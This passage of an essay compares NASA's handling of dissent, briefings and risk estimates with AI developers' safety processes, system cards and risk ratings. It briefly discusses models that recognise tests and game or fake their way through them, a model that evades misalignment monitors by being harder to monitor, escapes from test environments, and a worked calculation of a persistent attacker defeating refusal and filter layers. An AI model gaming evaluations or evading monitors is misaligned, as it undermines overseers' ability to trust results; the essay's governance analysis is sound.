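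The arrangement had some weaknesses. Normally a dissent would have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin was already at the first one. He formally accepted the risk the day before the officials signed, so their notes recorded objections he had already overruled. The rescue plan was also less reliable than it sounded, since the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor acknowledged that NASA would have had no time to change them.

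NASA posted the certificate on its website on 20 June, 11 days before the planned launch, and both dissenters explained their dissent to reporters the next day. Discovery took off on 4 July and returned safely. The dissent did not delay the flight or change the tank, and neither man had the power to stop the launch alone. In 2002, a task force had proposed giving an independent safety organisation one of three "keys" to each flight, which would have let it veto a launch. Even with a veto, O'Connor might well have let Discovery fly, given what he wrote on the form.

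STS-121 was also a fairly easy test of how NASA handles dissent. O'Connor and Scolese were among the most senior people at NASA, and Griffin described them as "long and valued friends". They objected to the risk to a vehicle, and both were willing to stop pressing their objections.

### The Starliner crewed test

NASA's technical authorities faced a less friendly environment in 2024, when the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the space station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach. Starliner recovered four and docked, and NASA spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts could safely return in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Their eight-day test had become an eight-month expedition, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*.

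NASA made the cautious choice, but some of the 66 people its investigators interviewed remembered shouting in meetings. According to a passage of the investigators' report quoted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), managers at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program kept conveying that they were ready to undock. The technical authorities felt that these managers undervalued or ignored their views. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Getting more data analysed before the final decision required what the investigators called "governance intervention".

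The sceptics had good reason to worry. During the empty capsule's return, another thruster failed, leaving only one to control the capsule in that direction. According to the investigators, any crew aboard would have died if that one had failed too.

NASA ran its Starliner meetings in a way that made dissent harder. The mission managers published no agenda, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that settled how the crew would return. The reviewers of STS-121, by contrast, had a scheduled vote and a form to sign. NASA's outside safety panel argued that declaring a mishap or a serious close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had to decide. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that leaders had failed to notice the breakdown and step in, according to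 Scientific American. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

The technical authorities' independence may have helped them keep insisting on more analysis, but it did not make the programme's managers want to hear from them. An engineer who expects a manager to ignore him is unlikely to start a procedure that requires writing a joint paper with that manager.

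### Breaches and disagreements at AI developers

AI developers also have channels for employees' concerns, but these mostly deal with broken rules. O'Connor and Scolese thought NASA should fix the ramps before flying, without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. By contrast, someone at Marshall in 1985 who learned that Mulloy had kept the launch constraint from Level II could have reported a breach, even if they thought the boosters were safe.

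Anthropic lets staff report potential breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company promises to investigate, document what it finds and protect the reporter from retaliation. It also updates its board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. One advantage over NASA's procedure is that a junior employee can report a problem without confronting a manager.

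It would not help an employee who thinks that a release follows every rule and is still too dangerous. The policy leaves that judgement to the chief executive and the officer, so they can get it badly wrong without breaching the policy. The employee would do better to comment on a draft Risk Report, since the executives see staff feedback before they approve it. But that feedback is about the report, not about whether to release a model, and some releases have no new report.

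| Channel | Subject | Anonymous? | Response | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's formal dissent | A decision that the dissenter thinks is against NASA's interests | No | Written decision, with a right of appeal | Not required |
| Anthropic's noncompliance report | A possible breach of the policy | If the reporter wishes | Investigation, with updates to the board | At Anthropic's discretion, in serious cases |
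| Anthropic's feedback on a Risk Report | Weak methods, missing evidence or unclear points | Not specified | None promised | Not promised |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is slightly broader as written. Employees can use the company's policy on raising concerns to report possible violations of the framework and to question how OpenAI is carrying it out. An employee could probably use the policy to object to a release, but OpenAI does not promise a written answer from the person who approved the release.

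The law also focuses on breaches and grave dangers. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and regularly update their directors on the reports made through it. A safety researcher who thinks a model needs another month of testing might struggle to show that the danger is specific and substantial, and colleagues in other jobs may not be covered.

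In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Anthropic now promises that its agreements with employees will not prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly.

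Some employees have dissented by leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. A resignation is hard to ignore, but it removes the dissenter from later decisions. Leike criticised the company's general direction, so readers can't tell from his statement whether he had opposed any particular release, or what answer he got.

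Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to publish an employee's objection to a release. OpenAI came fairly close to publishing one when it acknowledged that some testers were uneasy about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it did not disclose whether any of them had opposed the launch. Anthropic's outside reviewers have more freedom than its staff. When the company commissions a full public review, it asks them to publish any disagreement with a Risk Report's key claims.

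Companies have understandable reasons to keep internal objections private. A signed no-go from a safety researcher would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued the developer, and some staff might be less candid if they expected the public to read their comments. A developer could avoid part of this problem by publishing how many reviewers opposed a release and their main reason, without naming them.

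## Briefing slides and system cards

A warning can fail to reach decision-makers even when nobody overrules the person giving it. During Columbia's last flight, in January 2003, Boeing's engineers wrote down the main weakness in their analysis of the foam strike, but the managers who met the next morning to discuss the strike did not hear about that weakness.

### Boeing's thirteen slides

The engineers used Crater, a formula that Boeing had calibrated with small pieces of debris, to estimate how deeply the foam had cut into the heat-resistant tiles under the wing. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003) presented the results in 13 slides dated 23 January. At one spot, Crater predicted a gouge 4.7 inches deep in tiles less than 3 inches thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath.

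The engineers doubted this result for two reasons, according to the investigators' account published by Spaceflight Now. Crater had predicted too much damage in tests, and it ignored the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. They made the first argument on the sixth slide, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" meant that the formula erred on the side of predicting damage.

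At the bottom of the same slide, they noted that the flight was "significantly outside of test database". The foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch test pieces, though investigators later put the ratio at about 400. This difference in size undermined the slide's title, because a formula that overestimates the damage from a small chip of foam may not overestimate it for a piece that Boeing's analysts compared to a large cooler.

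The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed a critique of this slide on page 191 of its report. Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who specialises in presenting information, wrote the critique. The slide used six levels of hierarchy for 11 simple sentences, and the most important fact came last. The engineers also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, to mean anything from barely detectable damage to damage that would kill everyone aboard. Tufte proposed a more accurate title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models."

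His criticism of the slide is fair, but other slides in the deck were more alarming. The fifth was titled "Significant Tile Damage". On the seventh, Parker and colleagues compared the strike with one on an earlier flight, STS-50, where a similar piece of foam had left a half-inch gouge. They estimated that the foam that hit Columbia drove about ten times as much energy into the tiles, because it had probably struck at a steeper angle.

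The most dangerous mistake was the reasoning on the eighth slide, which a clearer layout would not have corrected. That slide was about the front edge of the wing, which the foam had breached, rather than the tiles. The edge was made of panels of a hard material called reinforced carbon-carbon. The engineers acknowledged on the second slide that they had no data from tests of foam against these panels, so they used data on ice. Ice hitting at 20 degrees would have cut 0.28 inch deep, and a panel was 0.233 inch thick. They still concluded that a foam strike at 21 degrees, the steepest angle anyone had reported, was not a problem, because foam is softer than ice.

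### From forty minutes to three

The finding then passed through several people in about an hour on the morning of 24 January:

| Stage | What people received | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Debris team's final preparations, 23 January | Draft slides | A slide asking for pictures of the wing, which managers had already refused |
| Briefing to the Mission Evaluation Room, 7 a.m. | Slides and a 40-minute talk that stressed the uncertainties | The request for pictures |
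| Mission management team, 8 a.m. | A spoken summary of about three minutes | The slides, and the gap between the foam and the test pieces |
| The chair's restatement | No burn-through, so no safety issue | The remaining uncertainty and an unfinished case |
| Signed minutes | Other business | Any mention of the strike |

The Mission Evaluation Room was the group of engineers who supported a flight in progress. So many people came to its briefing that some had to stand in the hallway. Its manager, Don McCormack, then summarised the findings for the mission management team, which Linda Ham chaired. Before he spoke, another official had told the meeting that the crew had been assured there were "no concerns".

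McCormack said that the analysis was incomplete and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam, where it had hit and at what angle. But he did not say the engineers were using their formula far outside its tested range. He reported that they saw no potential for a burn-through, and Ham took this to mean the damage would only need repairs after landing.

Ham also asked whether foam of this size had hit a shuttle before. It had, but the comparison with STS-50 on the seventh slide would have shown why that was not very reassuring. According to the investigators' account in Spaceflight Now, nobody asked a technical question or requested a written paper. Some people listening by phone could not hear part of the discussion.

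Parker and colleagues had concluded that a safe return was "indicated" only if the unfinished analysis of several missing tiles also came out well. McCormack told Ham on 27 January that work had continued after his first report and that the final conclusion was the same, so leaving out the condition probably did not change the outcome. The missing comparison with the test data was more serious because it affected every tile calculation.

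The slides also circulated by email, so some managers may have seen them. At the meeting, though, the managers relied on McCormack's summary, so the design of the sixth slide can explain their decision only indirectly. Ham and another official signed minutes that did not mention the strike, and investigators had to use a recording to establish what she and McCormack had said.

### Whether PowerPoint was to blame

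The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the slide part of a wider habit. NASA officials kept giving the board slides instead of the technical reports it expected, and the board called this use of PowerPoint "endemic". It also noted that people filter out explanations and supporting detail as information moves up a hierarchy.

In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a discussion on his website, Tufte (2003) went further and called PowerPoint "inherently defective". He thought it was unfair to blame its users because some methods of presentation are worse than others. In *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, he later claimed support from the Return to Flight Task Group, an expert panel that reviewed NASA's work in 2005.

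Don Norman, an expert on design, disagreed with Tufte in an interview quoted in Atkinson's *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*. He argued that the engineers had buried the point about the test data because they did not think it was important. He thought the real fault was their analysis, and that Tufte was "criticizing the symptom". Design Observer (2003) also doubted that PowerPoint was a major cause, because many people at NASA and Boeing had thought the foam was dangerous and NASA's culture had led others to ignore them.

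Norman's explanation fits the eighth slide well, since the engineers plainly stated their mistaken conclusion about the wing's front edge. It fits the sixth less well, because someone thought the size of the foam was worth including, and a written report would have given that person room to explain its implications. McCormack could also have given the report to the management team. But the engineers had concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the crew, so a better document might only have made managers less confident in the wrong answer. That could still have mattered if it had persuaded them to ask for pictures.

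Bad slides don't always lead to a bad decision. In 2006 Tufte examined 33 slides on the external tank from the readiness review for STS-121, the flight that NASA's chief engineer and safety chief voted against. He complained that about ten slides' worth of space was essentially empty and that the main slides often lacked units of measurement. But he thought NASA had analysed the risks thoroughly, and said he would have voted to launch.

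### Cards too long to read

AI developers' system cards have nearly the opposite problem. They have room for every qualification, but few people will read them all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, is 319 pages long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long post reviewing the card, acknowledges skipping parts of it.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that he skips much of a typical system card because the material needs to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as a reader would expect. If he is right, a card is partly a record for later disputes, and developers have good reason to make it long. This makes it less useful for telling people about the risks of a model they are about to use.

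Most customers who read anything about a new model probably read the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with the models' achievements, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It mentions near the top that Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but its section on safety and alignment is the fourth of five.

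The opening summary of a long card therefore does the same job as the title of a slide. Two recent summaries can be compared with Boeing's slides:

| | Boeing, January 2003 | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion | Safe return, if the last analysis agreed | Low risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Fewer signs of serious misbehaviour than in GPT-5.6 Sol |
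| Evidence against it | Foam 640 times as large as the test pieces | Recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests | Astra is harder to monitor than Sol |
| Where that evidence appears | Bottom of slide 6 | Executive summary | Safety overview, which starts on page 4; details on pages 43 to 70 |
| Stated uncertainty | One analysis unfinished | Greater than before | Models may recognise that they are being tested |

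Both AI developers put awkward evidence near the front, a much better placement than Boeing's. Anthropic disclosed in its executive summary that it had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. It referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the fuller argument, so they need a second document to judge whether raising the rating by one step was enough.

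OpenAI reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better only if the flags catch most of that behaviour. A model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags without behaving better. OpenAI listed its finding about monitoring two points later in the same overview, so a careful reader can connect the two results, but someone who remembers only the 54,000 tasks will be too confident.

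The tests have a similar weakness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In the safety overview, OpenAI refers readers to the card's alignment section for how this affects the results. According to the card's table of contents, that section runs from page 20 to page 43, and the material on models that game or fake their way through tests starts on page 37. A sentence in the overview on how much test recognition weakens the main conclusion would reach far more people.

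### Published on the day of release

Boeing's engineers finished their slides while NASA could still act on them, but a system card usually reaches the public after the developer has decided to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and promised details of its tests in the system card "at launch". The launch came two days later, so outsiders could read OpenAI's conclusion before they could examine most of the evidence.

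OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the model itself on 17 November. Mowshowitz published his review of the card four days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, had reviewed the card for Anthropic's previous release two days after its launch. Reviews published after a launch are too late to influence the decision to release, but the developer can still act on the criticism unless it has published the model's weights.

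Some outside testers see a model earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates on which the biosecurity organisation worked with OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
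| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary and its full report |

SecureBio tested whether the model would help people evade screening. With the separate filters turned off, an early version rarely refused the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection. OpenAI still fixed it because SecureBio reported it before launch, whereas a system card published on release day would have come too late to prompt the change.

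A card can also change after publication. Two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected a description of one result and fixed the labels on several figures that had the wrong model name. It listed these corrections in a changelog at the front, which is good practice because someone studying the release later needs to know which version people had read.

Boeing's slides show how hard this can be without a changelog. Surviving copies are dated 21 February 2003 at the foot, almost three weeks after the accident, perhaps because the software updated the date automatically. The copy in the board's report attributes some test data to STS-107, Columbia's own flight, but the full deck attributes it to STS-87. The difference is probably a slip, but it leaves some doubt about exactly what the engineers showed.

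### Late and missing cards

In 2025 three major developers released models without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by calling the first release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model, though it posted some safety results in May. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card in late August. Before then, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

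OpenAI had the best reason of the three, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than the strongest models the company was about to release. But developers choose their own labels, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". A rule based on how many people can use a model would be harder to avoid than one based on whether its developer calls it experimental.

OpenAI's practice has since become more thorough. On 26 October 2026 it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with separate sections on jailbreaks, health advice, deception and other subjects. An addendum suits a closely related model because readers can concentrate on what has changed. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. A delay like Google's would now be hard to justify for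 a model that the law covers, but a company can still wait until release to publish its evidence.

### The paper behind the decision

Companies base release decisions on internal documents rather than on system cards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group works from the internal Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, while the public system card contains findings the company has chosen to publish, sometimes with redactions. Companies have good reasons to leave some things out. For example, a full account of how testers got past a safeguard against biological weapons would help people who wanted to do the same.

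The difference matters most when someone wants to know what the person approving the release understood. Astra's card has more than 70 pages, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the chief executive read all of the evidence behind it or was given an aide's summary as short as McCormack's. A very thorough card could even mislead readers, who may easily assume that whoever approved the release knew everything in it.

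NASA's investigators could compare the slides, the recording and the minutes to find the step at which each warning disappeared. An AI developer could allow the same comparison by keeping everything its approver received, including a recording or notes of any spoken briefing. The developer would not have to publish this material, but it could state in the system card that the material exists and which model version it describes.

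## Risk in words and risk in numbers

Words for probability, such as "low" or "unlikely", can mean many different things, as "significant" could on Boeing's slides. Before Challenger, NASA's managers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle as a number, which allowed Richard Feynman to show that they were far too optimistic, and by how much.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

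If each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss, and one flight does not affect the next, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Challenger was on the shuttle's 25th flight, and the programme ended after 135:

| Chance of loss per flight | At least one loss in 25 flights | At least one loss in 135 flights | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 74% | 1.35 |
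| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.13% | 0.00135 |

The 24 safe flights before Challenger did little to settle the disagreement, because NASA had a 79 per cent chance of getting that far without an accident even if the engineers were right. The flight record became strong evidence only with the loss of the 25th flight. That sequence of 24 successes and a failure was nearly 800 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'.

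Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with NASA's managers, about how likely the main engines were to fail. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also made his own rough estimate of engine risk. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission ran each engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The model is crude, but a critic can see exactly which assumptions to dispute. For example, someone who trusted the recent repairs might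 expect a surprise only every 500,000 seconds, which would halve the risk.

### Why NASA preferred words

NASA had tried calculating such risks in the 1960s. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, one analysis put Apollo's chance of success below 5 per cent. NASA's administrator thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) also link NASA's retreat from such analysis to its pessimistic results. Some details may have been embellished, since NASA's own guide to risk assessment introduces the story with "Legend has it".

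If the 5 per cent figure is genuine, NASA had some reason to distrust the method. Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the moon did so, and all seven came home. Either the calculation was far too pessimistic or the engineers removed most of the dangers after seeing it.

NASA had estimates of risk before Challenger and did not use them well. Jones therefore goes too far in arguing that abandoning the calculations led NASA to accept an unsafe shuttle design, and that this was the fundamental cause of the accident. NASA needed the estimates for missions that would carry plutonium, which an accident could scatter. The first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that these figures had "no quantitative justification at all".

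The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, based his estimate on the flight record. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design errors and thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought that with great care NASA might do better than 1 in 100, but would probably not reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

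NASA had more respectable reasons for preferring ratings such as Criticality 1. Engineers can rate the consequences of a failure without any statistics, and the ratings show which parts need the most attention. Ten years after Challenger, GAO found that NASA still relied mainly on qualitative methods, and that cost, a lack of expertise and a lack of data had slowed its adoption of quantitative ones.

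Nobody can add up thousands of Criticality 1 ratings to find out how dangerous a flight is. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues wrote in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that NASA's qualitative methods had made risks difficult to rank and impossible to combine.

### How a fault tree works

Probabilistic risk assessment combines the risks, starting from parts whose failure rates engineers can estimate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of NASA slides (Boyer, 2018), describes two kinds of diagram. An event tree follows a mission through time and branches wherever something could succeed or fail. During re-entry, for example, the thrusters, heat shield, landing gear and several other systems all have to work. A fault tree traces each failure on the event tree to individual valves, pumps and human errors.

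The fault tree joins these causes with two kinds of gates. At an "or" gate, any one cause is enough to produce the failure, so analysts can approximate its probability by adding those of the causes if they are small. At an "and" gate, all the causes must occur, so analysts multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent. The probabilities come from the shuttle's own problem reports, manufacturers, databases from other industries and, where data are scarce, expert opinion.

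Boyer gives an example in which a system fails only if all its valves fail, and each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In the second column of results, 4.7 per cent of valve failures have a cause that disables every valve at once, such as a shared design error:

| Valves | Chance of system failure if valves fail independently | Chance with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 21,000 |
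| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 21,000 |

With two valves, ignoring the shared cause understates the risk by a factor of 48. Once the model includes that cause, adding a third valve barely reduces the risk, although Boyer notes that a more refined model would show some benefit. The booster joint had the same weakness, because cold and the bending metal affected both O-rings at once.

### What the shuttle assessments found

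NASA and its contractors estimated the risk many times. Most of the figures below come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. The figure from just after Challenger comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, the figure for 1988 from The New York Times (2005), and the last two from Hamlin and colleagues.

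| Assessment | Chance of losing the shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| 1982, mostly engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 |
| Just after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
| 1988, when flights resumed | 1 in 50 |
| 1995, covering some systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2006, full model | 1 in 67 |
| 2009, full model | 1 in 85 |

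The most optimistic risk estimate after Challenger, 1 in 254 according to The New York Times, came five years before NASA lost Columbia. The analysis behind it did not combine the shuttle's main elements, so it was poorly suited to finding a danger like the foam strike.

The 2009 model was far more thorough, with contributions from almost 200 people. It gave a range as well as an average, from 1 in 59 at the pessimistic end to 1 in 123 at the optimistic end. The largest single danger was a strike by a tiny meteoroid or orbital debris, which made up 31 per cent of the total risk. Debris during ascent had fallen from first place in 2006 to third, partly because the crew could now inspect and repair the heat shield or wait for rescue.

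Hamlin and colleagues wrote that their result "highly agrees" with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model and because two losses is a very small sample. The final record of two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, is statistically compatible with a constant risk per flight from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. It does rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, because the chance of two or more losses would then have been less than one in a million.

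NASA later applied the model to earlier shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had not fallen appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents revealed those causes. Successful flights had therefore given NASA more confidence without making the shuttle much safer.

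Benjamin and colleagues report a retrospective estimate of a 1 in 12 chance of losing the shuttle on its first flight. collectSPACE, quoting a newspaper account of the study, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. On the newspaper's figures, NASA should have expected two or three losses by the time of Challenger, but it had one. The same figures imply about a one in four chance of one loss or none, so they are plausible but may be somewhat high.

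Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed analysis in January 1986 would have put the risk of Challenger's last flight at about a fifth of its true value. If the true risk was 1 in 10, that analysis would have produced about 1 in 50. This is a large error, but the managers' figure would have been too low by a factor of 10,000.

### What would contradict "low"?

A good test of any statement about risk is to ask what observation would show that it was wrong. The main terms that AI developers use do unevenly on this test:

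| Term | What it describes | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, for biology | A model can help someone with basic training create a known threat | Novices who use the model do no better than those who don't |
| OpenAI: Critical, for cybersecurity | A model can break into many well-defended systems, or plan new kinds of attack by itself | The model keeps failing at such attacks, even when experts try to get the most out of it |
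| OpenAI: risk "sufficiently" minimised | The danger left after safeguards | Unclear without a stated limit |
| Anthropic: "low" or "very low" risk | The chance of a catastrophe | Unclear from the word alone |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | The point at which a model without extra protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Tests show that the model lacks the ability described |

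The capability terms are easier to test. OpenAI often treats a model as High or Critical because it can't rule that level out, and that precaution can be right even if the model turns out to be less capable. But a good enough experiment could still change the classification.

Claims about the remaining risk are harder to test. OpenAI puts figures on "severe" harm, but gives no probability at which such harm would become acceptable. NASA's criticality ratings also lacked such a probability. A year without a disaster would not contradict Google DeepMind's statement that a model "may" pose a heightened risk.

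Anthropic's wording shows both the use and the limits of a verbal scale. Anthropic moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and gave the fuller argument in its August 2026 Risk Report. The change told readers that Anthropic now judged the risk to be higher, and it showed that the rating responds to evidence.

But Anthropic's stated reason was that it had become less certain, which is different from concluding that a catastrophe is more likely. Hamlin and colleagues, for example, could have kept the same best estimate and widened the range around it if they had lost confidence in their data. When a risk rating is a single word, both kinds of change appear on the same scale, and readers can't tell them apart from the word alone.

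Risks described only as "low" also can't be combined across releases. Suppose developers make 20 releases in a year and call the risk of each one low. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 18 per cent if "low" means 1 in 100, and 0.02 per cent if it means 1 in 100,000. Before STS-121, officials similarly disagreed over whether foam damage was "probable", because they had different numbers of flights in mind.

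A numerical risk estimate also needs a unit. NASA could estimate risk per flight, but an AI model has no obvious equivalent. The risk from a single request is very different from the risk of keeping the model available to millions of people for a year.

### Setting a limit in advance

SaferAI researchers have proposed that developers state the greatest risk they will accept, giving both a probability and a severity. A company might accept, for instance, no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 50 people. It would then translate that limit into things it can measure. If a model scored above a certain level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards would also have to reach a certain level.

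Stelling and colleagues used this approach to score frameworks, and all twelve companies scored less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. They criticised the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and argued that an explicit limit makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. A developer that moved its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would have to explain why, but it could quietly change what it means by "acceptable".

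The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to set criteria for accepting risk in advance, but the criteria don't have to include a probability. Signatories must normally define measurable tiers for each systemic risk and explain how they use the tiers, with a margin for error, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and can also include estimates of the risk itself. Signatories must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but they can do so in words such as "moderate".

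### A small model of misuse

A fault tree for AI misuse can start with numbers that developers already publish. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, so 8.5 per cent got past the model. Suppose that a separate filter checks its answers and misses 5 per cent of the forbidden ones. That second figure is invented for illustration, and so is the attacker below, who makes 200 attempts:

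| Assumption about the two layers | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 200 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.4% | 57% |
| The filter misses a quarter of the answers that get past the model | 2.1% | 99% |

The calculation is the same as for the valves and the shuttle flights. A safeguard that stops more than 99 per cent of individual requests can still fail against one person who keeps trying. If the company blocked the attacker after ten attempts, the figure in the first row would fall from 57 to 4 per cent. The inputs are too rough to establish how safe Astra is, but on this model, catching repeat offenders quickly might reduce the risk more than slightly improving the filter.

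Estimating actual harm would take several more inputs, including the number of serious attackers, the chance that the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one, and the damage from each success. Developers have much less evidence about these, so most would come from expert judgement.

### Objections to numbers

AI developers have no failure statistics for the disasters that worry them most, and this is the most common objection to putting the risk in numbers. In 1985 NASA had none for the loss of a shuttle either, but Feynman's answer was that a risk that is not tiny usually shows up first in troubles and near failures. AI developers have plenty of those to count, such as successful jailbreaks, escapes from test environments and alerts that staff handled too late. Counting them works less well for a danger that gives no warning, or for a new model that behaves differently from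 earlier ones.

New systems also tend to be worse than analysts expect. Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28 per cent of the first few launches of 19 rocket types failed, compared with a long-term average of about 7 per cent. In a 2014 version of the paper, they compared a landmark 1970s study of nuclear safety with the later record. The study had predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but three occurred in about 15,000 years, which is four times the predicted rate. The study had not covered the causes of two of them.

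They recommend adding a margin for dangers that analysts have missed or underrated. An AI developer could do the same by multiplying its risk estimate by, say, five before comparing it with its limit. The right multiplier for AI might be much larger, since each new model is partly like a spacecraft on its first flight. A developer that uses no multiplier is assuming that its analysts have thought of nearly everything.

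Adaptive users are a more difficult problem because, unlike a valve, they look for new ways to cause a failure. Someone who finds a jailbreak can share it, and thousands of people may then use a method that was rare in testing. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Developers can allow for some of this by estimating the chance that a skilled team defeats the safeguards in a month, instead of the chance that a single request does, and by updating the estimate when attackers learn something new. Even so, an estimate made before release may be out of date within days. A rating of "low" has the same problem, although readers are perhaps less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

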